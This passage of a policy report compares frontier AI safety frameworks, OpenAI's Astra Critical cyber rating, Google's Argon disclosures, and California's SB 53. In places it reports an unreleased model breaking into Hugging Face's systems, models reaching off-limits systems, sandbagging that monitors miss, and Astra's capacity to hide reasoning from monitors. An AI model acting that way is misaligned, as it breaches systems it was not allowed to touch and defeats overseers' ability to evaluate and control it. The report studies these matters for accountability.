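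### The replacement announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year, but did not promise to publish the results. In May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI used milder language in its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader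 approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it.

The post cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI also argued that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as they grow more capable, so its safeguards must cover training as well as release.

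OpenAI replaced much of the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore misleading when it says that most of the framework dates from 2023. It also says that the framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The 2023 version required tests throughout training, on a schedule tied to computing power, whereas the 2025 version applies to a model during development only if OpenAI forecasts that it could pose a severe risk. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model that broke into Hugging Face was unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. The incident shows the weakness of making precautions depend on a forecast, though more tests might not have prevented it.

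OpenAI introduced several new rules in the August post itself. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

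By early December 2026, OpenAI had published more posts but apparently no new framework. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run. In it, OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass between training, internal use and public release. Around the start of December, the company's leaders proposed capability thresholds and safeguards for the whole industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

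### Rating models under the old text

On 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, its *Path to Astra* declared that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. It linked to the framework of April 2025. Using the old text was better than using an unpublished draft, because readers could look up what "Critical" meant and see that OpenAI had lowered this threshold in 2025. The first version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack, but under the 2025 version, finding and exploiting such flaws in many well-protected systems was enough.

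The old text is much less useful for working out what OpenAI then had to do. For Critical cyber abilities, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The text does not contain that standard. OpenAI had expected to add one before the level was reached, but had not done so when Astra reached it.

OpenAI described stricter controls in its August posts, paused Astra work that did not meet them, and let some of the rest continue. A reader could reasonably treat these controls as the missing standard for Critical models, in which case OpenAI followed its rule. A stricter reader could object that a list of security measures in a blog post is not such a standard, and that OpenAI should have stopped all Astra development until it published one. The framework does not settle the dispute, because it does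 not specify who decides whether a standard is adequate or where OpenAI must publish it.

Changes to rules in blog posts are also harder to track. If OpenAI extended the 30-minute limit to two hours, it would have no changelog for recording the change, and outsiders would have to notice that a later post gave a different number. OpenAI had good reasons not to wait for a complete rewrite before tightening its security, but it could have added the new rules to the existing framework as a dated amendment.

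The people drafting OpenAI's new thresholds already know how Astra performs, which raises the suspicion that they are setting the thresholds to suit it. As with Anthropic and Mythos 5, OpenAI could remove much of that suspicion by publishing Astra's rating under both the old and new versions of the framework.

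## OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company had earlier introduced the High rating in biology and in cybersecurity as precautions.

OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer for the user. It did so though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

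The first High rating in cybersecurity came later. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, OpenAI's models solved 27% of its "capture the flag" exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden text. By December the company was planning as though any new model might be High, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 it gave the rating, again as a precaution, to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog group challenged the model's release under a new California law.

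| Date | Model | Rating | Finding or precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Finding |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
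| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High in both | "Treated as" High |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | Unclear |

GPT-6 Cyber is a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, but does not say whether OpenAI had established that the model was at that level or chose the rating as a precaution.

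### What OpenAI had to show

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences against attack.

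The definition of High is similar but milder. A model qualifies if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The difference between the two levels therefore depends heavily on how well defended a target is and how many such targets count as "many", and the framework gives no number for either. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance but treats them only as indications, which its Safety Advisory Group weighs against the other evidence.

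On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days that had shown "significant advancements". It gave almost none of its evidence and named no tests or scores, but it could hardly have published a full report that quickly.

The evidence OpenAI published in September was much better. In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, meaning it fully succeeded on every flaw at least once in five attempts. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's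 training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most relevant tests were on real, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

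An outside company, Irregular, also tested Astra's ability to attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

So the public evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems comes from OpenAI's own experts. Irregular's results don't contradict theirs, since a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed with more time or better tools. But Irregular's results don't confirm that Astra meets the part of the definition that separates Critical from High. OpenAI also describes only two successes on hardened targets, which is a small number to count as "many". It withheld the products' names because their makers might not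 have fixed the flaws yet, which is a good reason. Those makers can confirm that the flaws are real, but not that Astra found them without help.

 

The rating may well be right, but if the threshold had been a number, outsiders could have checked whether Astra passed it.

### What the rating required

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it had rated the model Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the company would not give a release date. The system card came out with the model, so outsiders could not examine the full evidence before release. But they had almost four weeks' notice that a Critical rating was possible, and OpenAI took most of its precautions during that time.

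| What OpenAI did | What the April 2025 framework required |
| --- | --- |
| Announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | Nothing, because it promises to publish results only for major releases |
| Told the US government that it would delay the release | Nothing |
| Tightened security around Astra and monitored all its use of tools | Extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but not these particular ones |
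| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | A halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Nothing for models below Critical |
| Arranged outside tests | Outside tests only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants them and they are feasible |
| Judged the safeguards sufficient before release | The same |
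| Limited advanced cyber work to a small group | Sufficient safeguards, of which limited access is one option |
| Published a summary of the safeguards | The same, with redactions allowed |

The announcement and the warning to the government were the clearest voluntary steps. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

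The pauses are harder to classify. Fortune connected the two-week training pause with the framework's rule about halting development. But OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its research systems, and the pause covered other models as well as Astra. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, until it had set stricter requirements for them.

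OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra was Critical. By the time the rule about halting development clearly applied, the company had already written new requirements and resumed its most important training, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. A careful company that saw a threshold approaching would do this, but so would a company that wanted to avoid a mandatory halt. OpenAI controls when it turns a suspicion into a finding, and the framework sets no deadline for doing so.

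A requirement that applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical would remove this choice. The framework comes close, because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But it requires the halt only once a model reaches Critical, and it doesn't specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as a forecast.

### Who gets the Critical abilities

OpenAI's rating describes what Astra can do without safeguards. Most customers get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and is backed by filters. OpenAI planned to give fuller access to a small group of testers first, then extend it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security professionals.

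OpenAI measured how often each version completed security tasks that have both defensive and offensive uses.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

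An ordinary customer got slightly less of this help from Astra, rated Critical, than from GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High. For either model, the type of access mattered far more than the rating. The figures don't measure the full difference in ability between the two models, because they come from a fixed set of tasks and Astra's greatest advantage is on harder ones. But they do show that a company deciding whether to let its staff use Astra would learn little from the Critical rating about what they could do with it.

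Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which OpenAI reserves for a higher tier, Daybreak Red. In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity, and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the widely used Linux operating system. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber the same rating as Astra, which refuses such work for ordinary customers.

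The rating still matters to everyone, including ordinary customers, because safeguards can fail. In tests without the additional filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies attacked the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

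Limiting access also does little about the other danger OpenAI identified, that Astra might attack a system without being asked. OpenAI relies on two safeguards to prevent this: training the model to stay within its instructions, and monitors that can stop its work. The monitors check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering. They sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security, and cover some of OpenAI's products more fully than others.

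### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether such monitoring could work on Astra. Its results in the system card cover how easily an overseer could follow Astra's reasoning and whether Astra could hide it.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that rate only on problems that take under 4 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI had limited time, did not test whether Astra actually evaded monitors, and could not complete its tests of longer tasks in which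 the model acts on its own.

All of this bears on whether OpenAI was right to judge the safeguards sufficient, but not directly on whether Astra is Critical, because that threshold concerns its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company disclosed prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of release. It argued, however, that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

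That argument became weaker six days later. On 9 September, OpenAI recorded in the system card's changelog that it had clarified how this test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The corrections are useful, but readers who judged the release by the original card did not have them.

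The ratings also depend indirectly on monitoring, because a model that deliberately did badly on a test could get a lower rating than it deserved. When OpenAI told Astra to do this and hide it, the company's monitors often missed the deception, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. It has not reported Astra deliberately doing badly on the tests used for its ratings. The problem does not affect the Critical finding, because Astra could not have faked breaking into a browser, but it could affect OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below High in speeding up AI research.

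### What readers learn from a precaution

OpenAI warned about Astra in August, 25 days before its finding. The warning gave officials and network defenders time to prepare, and OpenAI started tightening its controls before it had a complete set of tests. This extra time is the main advantage of a precautionary rating, and it is a large one when tests are slow and the danger is severe.

The disadvantage is that readers can't tell from the rating how likely the model is to have the ability. Suppose a company rates a model High whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If ten models rated High each have exactly a 10% chance, on average one of them will have crossed it. The company was right to apply safeguards to all ten, but a reader who thinks High means the model has crossed the threshold will conclude that all ten are dangerous.

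On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, but Fortune misread this and reported that the company had determined that the model was Critical. OpenAI also blurs the distinction between a model that may meet a threshold and one that does. In the system card's summary of ratings, it says that Astra "reaches" High in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed section it says that it is treating the model as High as a precaution and that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

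The biology tests show how uncertain the label can be. Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. One of the tests it passed had 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, but OpenAI also counted its refusals as correct, in case someone could get past them, which raised the score to 54. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but the resulting score reflects what OpenAI could not rule out more than what it found.

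Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still rating its most capable model High in biology as a precaution. Its models had changed greatly, but readers could not tell from the label whether the company had become more confident that they were dangerous. If OpenAI had marked each rating "cannot rule out" or "found" and dated any switch between them, readers could have followed any change in its confidence, as they did for Astra in cybersecurity.

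Astra has now reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a rating can't show that a later model needs more caution than Astra. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

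## Levels and revisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic report which threshold a model has crossed or might have crossed. Google DeepMind more often reports how close a model has come to a threshold. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, judge a model largely by the risk that remains after safeguards.

### How Google's thresholds fit together

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), abilities at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. To set them, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The CCLs cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm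 "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google assesses models at intervals, so a model could pass a CCL between assessments. To guard against this, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, much like the early warning in Anthropic's 2023 policy. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how far the model is from the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If the model is still far from the CCL, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is sensible if it was set too low, but the framework gives no values for these thresholds and doesn't commit Google to announcing changes to them.

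Since April 2026 Google has also had two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant but not severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomes the earlier trigger but points out that the TCL and the CCL for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain where significant harm becomes severe.

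A model reaches the lower CCL for AI research when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result. By then the acceleration has already happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold. The higher CCL is instead defined by the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

### Four versions in two years

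Google DeepMind lists every version of the framework with its date.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First CCLs, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | Announcement |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Covers AI that deceives its overseers; sets out a procedure for releasing models open to misuse | Announcement |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Adds a CCL for harmful manipulation; extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research | Blog post |
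| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adds TCLs; recommends stronger security for the misuse CCLs | Two sentences added to the September post |

Most of these changes made the framework stricter. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained for version 3.0 that models able to accelerate AI research are dangerous even inside the company, partly because developers are likely to use them to make other models. Google would therefore require a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use as well as before release.

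Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for all three kinds of misuse to a new "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's second level, with measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. In contrast, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Google only recommends Security Level 2+ and may decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

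Some provisions became looser. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no such schedule. Google assesses a new model before its first release outside the company, but may skip this assessment for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. Autonomy no longer has its own category.

Google also moved deceptive reasoning from an exploratory CCL in version 2.0 to a TCL in version 3.1, for which it requires no safety case. The practical loss may be small, since the earlier approach was only exploratory and Google now promises periodic assessments of such models, including the risks of using them internally. Readers would still find the change hard to spot in the changelog, which mentions that Google merged misalignment with AI research but not that it moved an ability it once called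 critical to the lower tier.

The changelog lists six items for version 3.1 but only dates and links for earlier versions. Readers can open the old texts and compare them, but Google doesn't label any item as a relaxation and gives few reasons for the changes. For TCLs, it says only that they will help it notice less extreme risks sooner. Fewer people may have read the changelog because Google didn't properly announce it. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) covered the same changes on 23 September, five months after Google made them.

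### When competitors are less careful

Google takes other companies' models into account whenever it decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if an equally capable public model has few safeguards. OpenAI uses the same argument but promises to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its requirements for this reason. Google makes no such promise, so outsiders might never learn that it accepted a risk because another company's model had few safeguards.

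Google's version is better designed in one respect. Its list of reasons for accepting the risk of deploying models that might be misaligned or might accelerate AI research does not include rivals' weaker safeguards. OpenAI's exception also covers such models, although the argument for it supports it only for misuse.

For security, though, Google allows the comparison in every category. Suppose four other developers have models at the cyber CCL and all protect them at RAND's second level. Google could call that level adequate for its own model despite recommending 2+, and each of the other four could justify its security by pointing to Google. Google warns, correctly, that its recommendations will achieve little unless the whole field adopts them, but this rule gives no developer a reason to adopt them first.

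### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card, the document in which it summarises a model's tests. On 9 April, Fortune reported that critics believed this broke promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit. Google replied that a report was coming.

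The card appeared later that month. In Fortune's second report, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google now said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". The expert worried that specially trained versions would get no separate results, although further training can markedly change a model's behaviour. Google published a separate card for one variant in August, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), so the worry proved at least partly unfounded.

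Timing was the larger problem. In the May update of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that the detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". By Google's definition, the public could use a preview for months before the full report was due. During that time, people could seek the model's help with cyberattacks just as they could after general release.

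In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. But the complaint was mainly about publication, not testing. Google has an arguable case that it kept to the wording of the commitments, since they set no deadline for a model card. Still, a promise of public transparency does little good if the company can wait until people have been using the model for weeks.

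Google's current framework would not prevent a repeat, because it normally requires an assessment before release but does not require Google to publish the result. Its disclosure section covers only what Google aims to tell governments, and may tell other organisations, about a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. In practice, Google does publish findings, and its website directs readers to its safety reports and model cards for them.

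### From an alert to Argon

Google has since disclosed much more. In November 2025 it published *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate report on how it had applied the framework to its next major model. The successor to that model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, according to a summary of the February 2026 card in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The alert was designed for this kind of finding, which gave readers notice that a later model might reach the CCL.

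That model may be Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September. Google at first withheld it from the general public, Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026). The model card has 14 pages and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217.

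In the report's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds:

- the CCL for cyberattacks
- the CCL for weapons, because of the biological information the model could provide
- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

Google could not rule out that Argon was getting close to a CCL, which is a weaker statement than OpenAI's in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The difference matters because a model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case before release, while one that is only close needs a response plan. Google said it had added safeguards in response to Argon's abilities, but its summary does not make clear whether it treated the model as having reached either CCL. Mowshowitz found the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. Labelling each threshold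 "reached", "treated as reached" or "not reached" would have removed the doubt.

Google was clearer about AI research. It found no significant acceleration in the overall process, but reported that some parts were becoming automated, with humans still involved. It also had outsiders test the model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, though its framework calls for external experts only "as needed".

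Google said it had expanded its reporting because models were advancing quickly and the public deserved more transparency and accountability. Mowshowitz praised the report's length, 217 pages, but often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. To follow risk from one model to the next, readers need the same comparison each time, however long the report is.

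### Meta's levels after safeguards

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and starts by describing catastrophes that a model might help someone cause. If a model would uniquely enable one of them, Meta classifies its risk as critical and stops development. A high-risk model would help significantly but would not be enough on its own, and Meta keeps it inside the company until it has reduced the risk to moderate.

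"High" means different things at Meta and OpenAI because Meta takes filters into account when it rates a model and OpenAI does not. A model that OpenAI rates High and releases behind reliable filters could be rated moderate at Meta. Someone who saw only the two labels would think that OpenAI had released the more dangerous model.

Taking safeguards into account when rating a model's risk makes sense when deciding whether to release a product, but it hides what the model could do without them. This was especially important for Meta's Llama models, because anyone could download the weights and train the safeguards away. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, experts criticised its model card too, and Fortune found it about as long and detailed as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

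Meta seems to have become more explicit with its next family of models, Muse. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares release documents and accompanying frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finds that those for Muse Spark, from April 2026, state thresholds and release rules more explicitly. Explicit rules make it easier to hold a company to its commitments, but they don't let outsiders check how the company applied them. Samadi cautions that at all four companies, the evidence that matters most for a decision can remain internal.

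### xAI's numerical limits

xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, which applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without one, as the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out. The final version came out in August. xAI suffered little beyond bad publicity, although the missing document was its own policy on severe risks.

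The final framework set unusually specific limits. xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests on restricted subjects, such as making weapons, and lied in fewer than half the cases on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. These limits are more precise than "many hardened systems" in OpenAI's definition of Critical, so an outsider with access to the model and a similar set of questions could run much the same test.

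A precise limit can still be a poor one. A model that lies 49% of the time would meet the limit on lying. The limit on restricted subjects measures how often the model refuses rather than what it is capable of, so a very dangerous model with good filters could get the same result as a harmless one. The 5% of requests that get through might also be the ones that matter, since an attacker can rephrase a question until the model answers.

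xAI reports its results in a card for each model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, followed the model's release by about six weeks. In it xAI divides the dangers into malicious use and loss of control. A month later, in *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it arranged its tests under abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. It ran them on a "near-final" version of the model, so the results describe something slightly different from what customers received.

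By April 2026 xAI was using another policy, the 2025 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Under it, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and describes the method and results for each. To compare these results with Grok 4's, readers must first work out which tests and limits carried over from the earlier policy.

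### The three companies compared

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheme | CCLs, with alert thresholds and TCLs below them | Moderate, high and critical, counting safeguards | Numerical limits on a model's answers (August 2025) |
| Where findings appear | Model cards and safety reports | Documents released with the model | A card for each model |
| Past versions | All four, dated and linked | Unclear | A draft and two named policies, all from 2025; no archive established |
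| Changelog | Itemised for version 3.1 only | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reasons for changes | Blog posts, very brief for version 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Example from 2026 | Argon may be approaching two CCLs and a TCL | Muse Spark, with more explicit thresholds | Grok 4.20, with results for three kinds of danger |

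## Laws that require companies to publish and justify changes

Google could publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the release because no law set a deadline. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has set one since January 2026. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change to it.

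### Who must publish what

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards,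 use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased weights, and risks from using models internally.

Large developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement. A public preview would normally count as a release, because the law exempts only access given mainly to develop or test the model. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or xAI's for Grok 4, would therefore be late under this law if the model was above the computing threshold.

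The law does not require companies to publish a risk level. Their thresholds "may" have several tiers, but a company could comply by summarising its results without giving a label like "High". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot see these summaries, even through a records request.

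### Thirty days to give a reason

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the phrase. Deleting a threshold would surely qualify. Rewording one should also qualify if it changes which models exceed it, but a company could call that a clarification. OpenAI's changelog described dropping its fine-tuning promise as "more detail", and Anthropic called its exclusion of sophisticated insiders a "minor revision".

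The deadline for publishing a change comes after the change is made, so outsiders get no advance warning. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 and released Mythos 5 on 9 June. If that threshold had been part of a framework under SB 53, Anthropic could have waited until 25 June, 16 days after the release, to publish the new wording and its reasons.

The law also sets no standard for the justification. A company does not have to provide evidence, list what the old version prohibited, or show that the change is safe. Anthropic's statement that its new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern" might have met the law's requirement.

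Under SB 53, a company may raise a threshold, remove a safeguard or abandon a promise to pause without an official's approval. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, has described the law as requiring companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". There is a reasonable case for this design, since a law that froze the frameworks would preserve their mistakes, and companies would make fewer promises if they could never withdraw them. But a company that expects to break one of its own rules can usually avoid a violation by changing the rule first.

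### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This exception could matter a lot in the case of the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Anthropic announced ASL-3 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after the law took effect, but the gap lasted until April. If the people responsible for the announcement did not know about the faulty setting, the exception might protect the company, though a court could still ask whether they should have checked. If they did know, the announcement would be much harder to defend.

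Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators could later compare the two versions, but ordinary readers have to trust the company's description.

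A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a serious incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have some of the same duties.

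Outsiders will rarely be able to tell that a company has broken its framework, so the law also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. These employees may report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

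### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

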